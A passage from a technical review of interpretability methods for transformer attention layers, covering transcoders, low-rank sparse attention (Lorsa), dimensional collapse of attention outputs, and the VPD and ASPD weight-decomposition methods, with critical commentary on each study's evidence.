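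To test whether features need several heads, the team trained a version in which each feature could use only the head with its largest loading. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. Both results are consistent with behaviours often being spread across heads, because a single-head dictionary has to represent such a behaviour once for each head, and each copy includes whatever else that head attends to. Some of the gap may also arise because the restriction rules out features that subtract one attention pattern from another, which were common in the full version.

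### Rules that move one dimension and copying that moves many

A copying behaviour has to appear as many transcoder features, as it does in the SAEs trained on attention outputs, and here those features share an attention pattern. Induction, for example, appeared as many features that relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had nearly identical loadings. Jermyn and colleagues found other clusters of features with similar loadings, including one for induction in code, one that tracked a token's position in its clause, and one that probably helped predict delimiters.

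The features in a cluster share an attention pattern, so they must differ in what they move. The size of a cluster is a rough estimate of how many dimensions a behaviour moves. If skip-trigrams and copying were two distinct types, there should be many tiny clusters and a few large ones, with little in between. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the loadings with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, and varied that number over a very wide range. The cluster sizes always followed a power law, in which larger clusters become steadily rarer without any gap. They concluded that attention behaviours may form a continuum. Some induction features might copy large parts of the residual stream and others small parts, and some generalised skip-trigrams might move a few dimensions.

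This reading is plausible, but a cluster's size is the number of features in it, not the number of dimensions they span. A dictionary with 100,000 features can divide one direction among several similar features, and it may give more features to content that is common in the training text. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, so this could produce a similar curve. A more direct test would measure how many dimensions the output directions in each cluster span.

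### Value vectors from two layers

Each transcoder covered one layer, so it might have split behaviours that span several layers. To check, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the concatenated value vectors of all heads. They trained one SAE on layer 4, one on layer 10 and a third on both together, choosing these layers of the 18-layer model because they had the clearest induction heads.

They compared the joint SAE with the two separate SAEs by adding up the separate SAEs' active features and combining their normalised errors. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features for the same error, or had an error about 0.3 lower with the same number of active features. They consider this significant evidence that attention features extend across layers.

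One problem with that conclusion is how Jermyn and colleagues combined the two normalised errors. They added them and divided by √2. If normalised error means the share of variance that an SAE fails to explain, this overstates the error of the separate SAEs. Two SAEs that each miss 20% of the variance in their own layer also miss 20% overall, but the formula gives about 28%.

The other problem is that value vectors don't depend on where a head attends. The residual stream can keep a feature such as "this word is a name" from layer 4 to layer 10. If both layers read it, the joint SAE can use one feature where the separate SAEs need two, even if the heads in the two layers never attend to the same places. If all the features overlapped this way, the number of active features would halve. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the two layers read much of the same content than that they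 share attention behaviours.

The team also used the joint SAE to check the power law. They calculated each feature's head loadings from the lengths of its decoder slices, as Kissane and colleagues did for attention outputs, and clustered the loadings again. The cluster sizes still followed a power law, so the restriction to one layer probably didn't cause the earlier result.

### The attention replacement layer

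The team's first and most ambitious approach was to learn new heads from scratch, including their attention patterns. An attention replacement layer has many more heads than the original layer and learns to produce the same output from the same input, and each of its heads counts as one attention feature. A penalty keeps the heads simple. In the form that Jermyn and colleagues considered best in theory, each head adds

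$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The range of $\beta$ reflects a view of what should count as one unit. Suppose $\beta = 3/4$ and all singular values are 1. Two unrelated skip-trigrams in separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, for a total of 2. In a shared head, both norms would be 2 and the penalty would be $4^{3/4} \approx 2.8$, so the penalty is lower when they are split. An induction head that matches in 10 dimensions and copies 10 others has a penalty of $100^{3/4} \approx 32$. Ten heads that each do all the matching but copy only one dimension would have a total penalty of $10 \times 10^{3/4} \approx 56$, so the penalty is lower when this behaviour stays in one head. The two arrangements of the skip-trigrams would have equal penalties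 at $\beta = 1/2$, and the two arrangements of induction would have equal penalties at $\beta = 1$.

Some heads in the replacement layer implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always "somewhat messy". Jermyn and colleagues think the most likely cause was poorly optimised training. Large numbers of heads were hard to train efficiently, the method left many choices open, and there was no clear measure for comparing those choices. The team thinks the approach could probably work with more effort, but turned to simpler experiments that each address part of the problem.

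### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement layer with a more restricted design, which they call Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction $r_h$ at the sources and writes one direction $w_h$ at the destination. It can have a complex attention pattern, but everything it moves passes through a single number:

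$$z^h_q = \sum_k A^h_{qk}\,(r_h^T x_k)$$

At each token, Lorsa keeps only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ and adds up their outputs $z^h_q w_h$. Training minimises the difference between this sum and the original attention layer's output. Each head is a value feature with its own direction, like a transcoder feature, but Lorsa learns its attention patterns instead of reusing the original layer's.

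He et al. would also have preferred one-dimensional matching, but the error rose sharply when they gave queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads have. This fits with the difficulty of reproducing attention patterns from rank-one query-key pairs. He et al. suggest that an induction head, for example, may need to match many different "previous token is X" features.

They therefore kept the original head dimension and had the heads in each group share query and key weights, with 64 heads per group in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Sharing one 64-dimensional set of weights among 64 heads takes as many parameters as giving each head its own one-dimensional set.

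| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original → Lorsa | 2.25 million → 18 million | 64 million → 512 million |

A group with shared weights is almost an ordinary head whose value features can switch on and off separately. The design fixes the number of value features per group, although the transcoder clusters varied widely in size. Different groups can learn similar patterns, so a large behaviour could still be split across several groups.

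The learned heads included narrower versions of known ones. Some performed induction only for surnames or abbreviations, and others continued number sequences or attended to the first token of the text. One head in Pythia performed induction only for "you". It read features for "you" and "your" at the source and wrote a feature that raises the logit of "you". Its attention depended on whether the current token matched the word before an earlier "you", such as "thank" or "with". This head drew almost equally on original heads 5.0 and 5.7. In a separate test of general induction, 5.0 contributed about six times as much as 5.7, so an original head's overall importance for a behaviour can differ greatly from its loading on one value feature.

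In Llama, the researchers found heads that each carry partial information about a number. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads moved information about the first number to the last token. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and the third to final digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads responded to the second number, one when it was from 55 to 99, another when it was from 38 to 63, and the third when it ended in 2. Only 62 meets all three of these conditions. Some of these heads also responded differently depending on the operation. One responded to any second number ending in 4 during addition, but only to 4, 24 and 40 during multiplication.

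To compare Lorsa heads with SAE features, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each one from its strongest examples, then use the description to predict activations or attention on other text. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. Lorsa heads are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE features, but a good description may not identify a separate behaviour. For example, three heads in the same layer of Pythia are all described as "abbreviations in parentheses". Lorsa may have divided one behaviour into three, or the description may be too general to show how the heads differ.

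The researchers also estimated how many original heads contribute to each Lorsa head in Pythia. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter needed two to account for 90% of the output, and the rest needed three or more. Elsewhere they say that about 25% are spread over several heads, which matches only the group that needs three or more.

Lorsa reconstructs attention outputs less accurately than an SAE of the same layer, as expected, since the SAE receives the output it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to predict it from the layer's input. Lorsa and the SAEs tend to make larger errors on the same tokens, and their errors point in partly similar directions, so some of the attention output may be hard for any sparse dictionary of this type to represent. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive, and early attempts to find Lorsa heads that feed into one another's queries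 or keys failed.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, later combined it with transcoders for MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers circuit graphs that use both for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. It also lists the query and key features that contribute most to each Lorsa head's attention score, combining value features with the QK attributions described in the previous section.

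### How few dimensions attention layers write to

Inactive features are a particular problem for dictionaries trained on attention layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, linked this to the number of dimensions that attention outputs occupy. They measured effective rank, which depends on how evenly the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a large set of activations are distributed:

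$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10, while two in a ratio of 9 to 1 give only about 1.4.

The effective rank of attention outputs was around 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across layers, datasets and four model families (GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3). In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers removed the attention output and then restored its largest components one by one. They recovered 99% of the lost performance with 39.1% of the dimensions, about 1,600 out of 4,096. Recovering the same share for MLP outputs took 95.3% of the dimensions.

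Part of the cause is the output matrix $W_O$, which shrinks some directions much more than others. Llama's 32 heads have 128 dimensions each, so they can fill all 4,096 dimensions only if no two heads write to the same ones. Wang and colleagues suggest attention superposition as an intuitive explanation for the overlap, but they didn't test it, and heads that share a function would overlap too.

In a public collection of SAEs for Llama, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead features, defined as features that never activate over 10 million tokens. SAE training usually starts from random directions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these fit attention outputs poorly because many of them lie partly in dimensions where the layer writes very little. They say they have found a correlation but haven't worked out the cause.

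They fix this by initialising the features in the subspace where most of the activity occurs. In an SAE with a million features, combining this initialisation with an optimiser that updates only features with a nonzero gradient reduced dead features from 87% to below 1%. At that size, the initialisation alone left many features dead, more than an existing method that adds a training penalty, but it still gave a better reconstruction. This suggests that many of the features the penalty kept alive contributed little, so the number of active features in a dictionary is a poor measure of how many things a layer carries.

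The same method worked for Lorsa. The researchers initialized each group of Lorsa heads with the query and key weights of one original head and placed the value features in the dimensions that head uses. This left fewer dead Lorsa heads and improved reconstruction. But this initialization could also bias Lorsa toward units that stay within single heads, so its results would be weaker evidence about how behaviours spread over heads.

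### Can matching and carrying be separated?

A head uses separate weights for its attention pattern and its values, but training could still pair certain content with certain patterns. Jermyn and colleagues reasoned that, if it does, features learned together with their attention patterns should describe the layer better than ordinary SAE features that the heads move afterwards.

The team first compared the text and attention patterns for transcoder features with those for SAE features, moving each SAE feature through whichever head carried it most in that text. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner, but the team considers this only weak evidence of coupling. The comparison was also uneven, because the SAE features could use only one head at a time but could switch heads from text to text, which transcoder features can't do.

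For a numerical comparison, they trained an encoder purely as an SAE and added a second decoder that moved each feature through a single head. They compared this with a single-head transcoder that could learn its own encoder. The SAE-based version did somewhat better when few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise it did about the same or substantially worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret, and often attended broadly or mixed unrelated behaviours. They concluded that matching and carrying are probably coupled and should be studied together.

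But the result has a simpler explanation. An SAE of the residual stream has to represent everything in the stream, including content that the layer never moves. A transcoder's encoder can ignore that content, so it would have an advantage even if what a head moves were unrelated to where it attends. A fairer baseline would train the encoder on the content the layer moves, without access to the attention patterns.

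Friedman and colleagues give an example in which a head's key features differ from its value features. Suppose an output feature is active when the previous token is an adjective. The head uses positional key features to find the previous token, and the output then depends on semantic value features from that same token.

When Friedman and colleagues searched for rules in GPT-2 small, they assumed for simplicity that the source features with the largest effect on an output were also the ones that attracted attention. About 100 rules were enough to describe most output features well, though results were worse in later layers. This suggests the assumption is often good enough for prediction, but they didn't compare it with a search that allows one feature to attract attention and another to affect the output. The assumption also fails for distractors like "twitter", which attract attention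 but work against the output feature.

Other evidence suggests that the query-key and value sides can vary independently. In the fuzzy induction and answer-selection heads that Luger and colleagues studied, the matching was complex but the OV circuit simply copied. In the line-width head, by contrast, the queries, keys and outputs all fell into separate clusters for the same three behaviours. These clusters don't establish that the two sides are coupled, because a head that copied everything would show them too. It would attend to different tokens in each behaviour, and the content of those tokens would differ.

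He et al. report that Lorsa heads with shared query and key weights often have related functions, but that some groups have no clear theme. In one experiment, learning the query and key weights together with the value features improved Lorsa only slightly. It left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 12.4% when it had to use the original heads' query and key weights.

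"Coupled" can mean either that value features are learned together with their attention patterns or that the same source features both attract attention and supply the content. Learning them together can make sense because a value feature is useful only if some attention pattern brings it to a position where later layers need it. The second meaning doesn't follow from the first, and changing the inputs to a head's keys and values separately would test it. In the adjective example, removing the word's meaning from the value input should change the output but not the attention, while removing the word's position from the key input should move the attention elsewhere.

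## Weight components shared by several heads

Software usually stores the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same with the keys, values and outputs. If we divide these large matrices into pieces instead of dividing each head separately, one piece can belong to several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that does this, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD divides up the model's existing weights, whereas transcoders and Lorsa learn a replacement for an attention layer.

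### Pieces that the model can do without

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent computes $v_c^T x$ from its input $x$ and writes the result along $u_c$. An SVD has the same form, but VPD's directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The sum is exact because it includes a remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small.

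There are infinitely many sums like this for any matrix. VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents on any given input. A second network takes the model's activations across the whole text and predicts a causal importance $g_c$ for every subcomponent at every token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token should not affect the model's predictions, and 1 means that it has to stay in full. To check this, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$:

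$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

Training penalises differences between the predictions with $W'$ and with $W$. It draws some masks at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted masks that increase this difference the most. The word "adversarial" refers to this search. Another penalty pushes the importances towards 0.

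The model must therefore keep working when unimportant subcomponents are removed in any combination, fully or partly. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important.

The same requirement makes VPD less likely to split one general mechanism into many narrow copies, a common problem with SAEs and transcoders. Suppose ten subcomponents could each do the whole job, and a different one was marked as important on each tenth of the inputs. The masks could then switch the other nine back on, making the output far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features available.

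A rank-one subcomponent can still have more than one function. In some decompositions, subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along $v_c$ or in the opposite direction. The researchers added a penalty on subcomponents that are important very often, which lowers the loss for splitting such a subcomponent in two relative to keeping it whole.

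### A small language model as a test case

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed all its matrices except the embedding and unembedding. The model has a 768-dimensional residual stream, rotary position embeddings, and six heads per layer with 128 dimensions each. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were important per token.

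The researchers looked most closely at layer 1, the second layer. Its query matrix uses only 15 subcomponents and its key matrix uses 48, compared with 226 for values and 97 for outputs. If we keep only these, the attention patterns of all six heads depend on 15 numbers computed from the destination position and 48 from each source position.

The decomposition is only approximately faithful to the model. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. The loss is 2.72 with all the subcomponents and no remainder, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.99 when the importances themselves are used as masks. The original model reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9% of its training compute.

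Masks chosen to do damage are a bigger problem. After 20 steps of gradient ascent, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, rising to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. This contradicts the claim that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because an adversarial search can exploit random interference from otherwise inactive parts of the model. But they think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

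### A separate strength for each head and distance

The rows of the large query matrix fall into six blocks, one per head. Dividing $u_c$ in the same way gives each head $h$ its own slice $u_c^h$, while the reading direction $v_c$ stays the same for all of them. With $c$ running over query subcomponents and $d$ over key subcomponents, the weights of one head are

$$W_Q^h = \sum_c u_c^h v_c^T, \qquad W_K^h = \sum_d u_d^h v_d^T$$

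We can substitute these into the attention score for two tokens a distance $\tau$ apart, where the rotary embeddings contribute the rotation $R_\tau$. Leaving out the remainders and the usual scaling, this gives

$$s^h_{qk} = \sum_{c,d} (v_c^T x_q)\,(v_d^T x_k)\,S^h_{cd}(\tau), \qquad S^h_{cd}(\tau) = (u_c^h)^T R_\tau\, u_d^h$$

Each combination of a query and a key subcomponent is a candidate query-key feature. It reads the same information from the two tokens in all six heads, and only its interaction strength $S^h_{cd}(\tau)$ depends on the head and the distance. The strength doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of a head's channels.

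The same pair of query and key subcomponents can affect the attention pattern in one head and have no effect in another. For example, suppose the query subcomponent has an activation of 2 at the destination and the key subcomponent has an activation of 3 at every source. In a head where the pair's strength is 0.5 at distance 1 and 0 further back, the pair adds 3 to the previous token's score and nothing to the others. In a head where its strength is 0.2 at every distance, it adds 1.2 to every score, which has no effect after the softmax.

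To compare heads, Bushnaq and colleagues subtracted each head's mean strength and divided by its standard deviation. They argue that differences in scale between heads are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax, but scale does have some effect, since halving all of a head's scores makes its attention more even. A pair can therefore stand out in a head's standardised figures even if it has little effect on that head's attention.

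### What the pairs in layer 1 do

The researchers studied three attention behaviours in this layer, which involve four pairs. Names such as q:316 and k:329 identify subcomponents of the query and key matrices. Head 1.3 is head 3 of layer 1, counting from zero.

| Pair | Query side | Key side | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| q:316, k:329 | Nearly every token | Nearly every token | Short distances, in several heads |
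| q:316, k:119 | Nearly every token | Punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words | Longer distances, in almost every head |
| q:308, k:218 | "Is", "seems" and other linking verbs | "It" | Head 1.3, then 1.5 |
| q:308, k:485 | The same verbs | "There", "here" and "it" | Head 1.3, then 1.5 |

The first pair makes heads attend to recent tokens. Head 1.1 is the clearest previous-token head in the layer, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but most of the other heads also attend substantially to that token. In several heads, the strength between q:316 and k:329 is high at short distances and low or negative at longer ones.

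To test the pair's role, the researchers ablated the layer's query subcomponents and measured the average attention at each distance. Only removing q:316 made a large difference, greatly reducing attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended to them strongly. This ablation doesn't isolate the pair, because q:316 also interacts with other keys. The researchers therefore subtracted only the contribution of q:316 with k:329 from the attention scores on a set of example prompts. This also removed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly.

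The second pair uses the same query subcomponent but a more selective key, k:119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly ones that mark a boundary in the syntax. Heads 1.0 and 1.5 use this pair to attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while 1.4 can attend to ones much further away. Head 1.1 seems to use it mainly to attend to the current token when that token is itself a boundary. The evidence is the interaction strengths and the pair's contributions on example prompts, and doesn't include an ablation of k:119. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the behaviour could help the model close brackets or track whether it is inside a quotation.

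The other two pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". q:308 is strongly active on most linking verbs, but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. For example, "was" activates q:308 in "he was excited", but there is no matching key, so removing q:308 makes no difference. Similarly, k:485 tends to be important only if a linking verb follows. VPD can detect this because the network that predicts importance also receives the later tokens.

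The detector for "it" makes obvious mistakes. For example, a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key subcomponents also overlap, since both respond to "it", although k:218 sometimes catches a case that k:485 misses. The researchers don't know whether a larger model or a later layer would have a cleaner version.

### Whether the heads really share a match

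Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have some weight in every head, and none is confined to a single head. This is weak evidence of sharing, because a random rank-one matrix would also have weight in every head. A subcomponent of the large query matrix has the same reading direction for all heads by construction, and nothing in VPD's training requires its slice for any head to be zero.

The size of a slice isn't well defined either. Doubling one head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves its attention scores the same but makes its query slices twice as large. Bushnaq and colleagues describe nonzero weight in several heads as only weak evidence of a distributed computation.

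VPD's importance penalty also favors shared subcomponents. If two heads read the same direction, one subcomponent can serve both and its importance counts once, while giving each head its own would double the penalty. A decomposition that confined each subcomponent to one head would be a useful comparison, much like the one Jermyn and colleagues made with transcoder features.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from the ablations. Removing q:316 takes the same direction out of the queries of all six heads. If the heads had relied on different directions to find recent tokens, some of them should have kept attending to those tokens, but the attention fell in every head where it had been strong. This is good evidence that the heads depend on a common input. They still compute their attention patterns independently, as heads in the same layer do, so whether to call this one mechanism or several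 similar ones is partly a matter of description.

The common input itself may not be very informative. q:316 is important on 96.7% of tokens and k:329 on 99.8%. If their activations were also constant, with values $a$ and $b$, the pair would contribute

$$a\,b\,S^h(\tau)$$

to a score, which depends only on the head and the distance. It would be a positional bias that makes each head favour certain distances whatever the text says. To produce such a bias with rotary embeddings, a head needs some part of its query and key that is present on every token. It isn't surprising that several heads would use the same one.

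The pair may also respond to content, since an activation can be important on nearly every token and still vary. Showing that it does would require evidence that its contribution varies between tokens at the same distance, and that this variation changes where the heads attend.

The pair for syntactic boundaries depends on content, but mainly at the source token. Because q:316 is active almost everywhere, a comma or newline attracts attention from nearly any later token within range. The query side therefore acts like the constant query-side bias in QK attributions and explains little about why one destination token attends differently from another.

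Only the pairs with q:308 select for content on both sides. They are also much less widely shared, with most of their effect in head 1.3, a smaller effect in 1.5 and almost none elsewhere. In this layer, the matches spread over many heads are therefore largely about position or about the source alone, while the clearest match between two kinds of word is mostly confined to one head. Bushnaq and colleagues say that at least one nearly always active subcomponent takes part in the vast majority of the layer's attention scores, so matches that select for content on both sides may be rare here, though a larger model could differ.

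### One match that carries different content

Heads that match tokens in the same way can still carry different information. To test whether the previous-token heads do, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces their OV circuits read from and write to. They gave more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary, and left out head 1.4, which seems to contribute little. They used each head's complete OV circuit, so VPD's shared reading directions don't determine the result.

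Compared with random subspaces, the subspaces the heads read were about as similar to each other or slightly less so, and those they wrote to were about as similar or slightly more so. The subspace read by head 1.1 overlapped with those read by heads 1.0 and 1.2 about as much as chance would predict, while the other heads read subspaces much less similar to its own. For the syntactic boundaries, the heads again read fairly different subspaces but wrote to somewhat more similar ones than expected.

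The researchers suggest that sharing a match across heads could let the layer move more information than one head can. Each head reads at most 128 of the 768 dimensions, so five heads could read up to 640. If their attention patterns were identical, the five heads would be equivalent to a single head with an OV circuit of rank up to 640.

They stress that the effects are very weak, and the random baseline is another reason for caution, because two unrelated heads would normally read largely different subspaces. On average, a direction in one random 128-dimensional subspace has only a sixth of its squared length in another. A result close to this baseline could mean that the heads divide the content between them, or that each head learned what to read independently. Telling these apart would require checking what the heads carry and whether later layers use it.

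More than a dozen value subcomponents tend to be important where k:119 is, so a single match seems to move many kinds of content. The same four value subcomponents are the most likely to be important with each of the two key subcomponents that work with q:308, and a fifth tends to accompany only k:485. These are correlations, and a value subcomponent could be important at a token because some other match moves it.

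A more specific example comes from layer 3, using the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A value subcomponent carries information related to women from "princess" to "lost", where an output subcomponent raises the probability of "her". Ablating that output subcomponent changed the model's top prediction to "his". The main query and key subcomponents along this route are important on almost every token, so the attention appears to be ordinary previous-token attention. The value feature makes the route useful for choosing a pronoun. With "prince" instead of "princess", the corresponding value and output subcomponents were different and less specific to gender, which suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default.

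### Tying pieces of weight to activation features

VPD learns mainly from the model's final predictions, which may say little about one matrix deep inside a large model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which trains subcomponents to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It predicts this output as

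$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^T x)\,u_c$$

Here $g_c$ is a gate that equals 1 at tokens where feature $c$ of an SAE is active and 0 elsewhere. ASPD trains this SAE on the residual stream at the same time as the subcomponents. Each subcomponent therefore has a direction it reads, a direction it writes, and an SAE feature that determines when it acts.

This gate has a different meaning from VPD's causal importance. For queries, keys and values, it depends only on the residual stream at that token, so a key's gate can be open even if no later token attends to that token. For the output matrix, the gate uses the stream after the attention layer has written to it, which already includes the output that the subcomponent is supposed to explain.

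ASPD also drops VPD's requirements that subcomponents add up to the original weights and that they be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements to a related method based on transcoders, and most results got worse. They still think the second requirement could help researchers edit mechanisms independently. Without it, deleting a subcomponent from the weights is harder to interpret, because the deletion subtracts $u_c v_c^T$ at every token, including those where the gate was closed and ASPD assigned the subcomponent no role.

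### Subcomponents in the IOI circuit

Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and examined the IOI circuit on one prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each head in the table, deleting the query and key subcomponents from the weights suppressed the attention the head is known for.

| Head | Query side | Key side | Attention |
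|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate-token | "John" | "John" | Second "John" → first "John" |
| 4.11, previous-token | Follows a name | Names | "Went" → "John" |
| 5.5, induction | Names | Follows a name | Second "John" → "went" |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | Prepositions | Names and pronouns, especially repeated ones | "To" → second "John" |
| 9.6, name mover | Prepositions, verbs and contexts related to people | Names | "To" → "Mary" |

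Head 4.11 also has a more general match between subcomponents that are active on every token of the prompt except the first. Deleting these subcomponents reduced attention to the previous token at many positions, while deleting the name-related ones had the largest effect at "went". Like the layer that VPD decomposed, this head seems to combine a general tendency to attend to the previous token with matches for particular content.

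The researchers then connected the heads by measuring how closely the direction one subcomponent writes aligns with the direction another reads. Output subcomponents for repeated names in head 3.0 and for induction in head 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to value subcomponents in head 8.6. The outputs of 8.6 fed the queries of the name movers. These links agree with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, which is encouraging because ASPD's training didn't use that circuit. But the analysis started from the known heads and looked for subcomponents that fit their roles, so it can't show whether the head-level circuit is missing something.

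Some of the subcomponents are too general to explain what the heads do. In head 5.5, the query side responds to names and the key side to tokens that follow a name. Both "and", which follows "Mary", and "went", which follows the first "John", fit this description, so the match doesn't explain why the second "John" attends to "went" instead of "and". Deleting the pair can still suppress the attention, because it removes what distinguishes both tokens from the rest of the text. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no subcomponent for "token after John".

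Similarly, they found no subcomponent for "Mary" in head 9.6. The value subcomponent with the largest estimated effect on the answer responds to words for women, and it strengthens an output for female names and weakens one for male names. This could be enough to choose between Mary and John, but not between two women. Wang and colleagues, however, showed that this head copies individual names. Analyzing prompts with two names of the same gender would show whether ASPD has missed part of the mechanism or spread it over several subcomponents.

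The case study also provides little evidence about sharing between heads. ASPD's query subcomponents span all 12 heads of a layer by construction, as VPD's do, but Cao and colleagues calculated each deletion's effect on the attention pattern of the head they were studying. The query, key and value matrices of a layer also use the same gates, so key and value subcomponents with the same number are active on the same tokens, such as those for names in 4.11. We can't use ASPD to determine whether the model itself links what a head matches to what it carries, because the method imposes such a link.

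### How ASPD compares with VPD in larger models

Cao and colleagues also compared the two methods on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, using four measures. The first is an intruder test, in which another language model is given five pieces of text, four that activate one subcomponent and one that activates a different subcomponent, and has to pick the odd one out. The second is the overlap between the sets of tokens that activate two subcomponents. Lower overlap means less redundancy.

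The other two measures use a separate SAE that the researchers trained on the matrix's output. For the matching score, they paired each subcomponent with the SAE feature they estimated it affects most. A language model then compared the texts that activate the two and rated the similarity of their meanings from 1 to 3. The score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs.

The precision of edits was measured by deleting the subcomponents with the largest estimated effects on one SAE feature. The share of the total change that fell on that feature was then divided by the same share for randomly chosen subcomponents. A value above 1 means that the edit was more precise than a random one.

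| | Gemma-2-2B: ASPD | Gemma-2-2B: VPD | Qwen-3-8B: ASPD | Qwen-3-8B: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test (chance is 0.20) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Overlap between subcomponents | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Matching score (chance is 0) | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Precision of edits (random is 1) | 2.7 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

VPD did badly on both models. Ignoring tokens where a subcomponent's importance was 0.1 or less, as Bushnaq and colleagues did in their own intruder test, raised its scores only to 0.22 and 0.26. Training VPD on the matrix's output as well didn't help much. However, ASPD's edits are precise only compared with random ones. In Qwen-3-8B, about 5% of the total change fell on the target feature, and the rest fell on other features.

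The tests cover only one matrix in each model: an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the output matrix of an attention layer in Qwen-3-8B, and another MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, where ASPD's lead in the intruder test was smaller (0.68 against 0.37). None of the three is a query, key or value matrix, so the scores don't measure how well either method separates attention matches in large models.

Three of the measures also favour ASPD's approach. A method trained to reproduce a matrix's output is likely to have tidier effects on features of that output, whereas VPD can ignore any part of the output that doesn't affect the final prediction. Subcomponents score well on the intruder test when each is active on similar pieces of text. ASPD ties each subcomponent to an SAE feature, and SAE training tends to make features consistent in this way. None of these tests measures whether the subcomponents are faithful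 to the original computation. The results are good evidence that VPD, as Cao and colleagues trained it, doesn't yet work on these larger models, but weaker evidence that ASPD has found the models' real parts.

### Models trained with mostly zero weights

VPD and ASPD both must find a useful way to divide weights that ordinary training has mixed together. Cao and colleagues contrast this with building a model whose weights are interpretable from the start, and cite *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper by Leo Gao and others at OpenAI. In models trained with most weights at zero, single query, key and value channels can serve as the nodes of a circuit.

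Mixing the channels of an ordinary head can leave every score unchanged, but when most weights are zero, most of these mixtures add nonzero weights. Suppose one query channel reads only the third coordinate of the residual stream and another reads only the eighth. Adding the first channel to the second, and adjusting the keys to compensate, would preserve the scores, but the second channel would then need two nonzero weights instead of one. Training that keeps most weights at zero therefore favours particular channels, up to their order and scale. Rotating the residual stream would likewise fill in the zeros in every matrix that reads from it, so the stream's individual coordinates can also acquire a meaning.

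In a weight-sparse model, each of these channels belongs to one head, so a match that several heads use would appear as several nodes, whereas VPD could represent it with one query and one key subcomponent. The larger difference is that a weight-sparse model learns under a restriction that ordinary models don't have, so its channels may describe that model very well without showing how an existing model such as GPT-2 small divides computation among its heads.

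## Describing a head's output by what later parts of the model read

A head's output can affect the model's predictions only through the later components that read it. We can therefore also divide the output by what those components read, regardless of which parts of the weights produced it.

### What each reader receives

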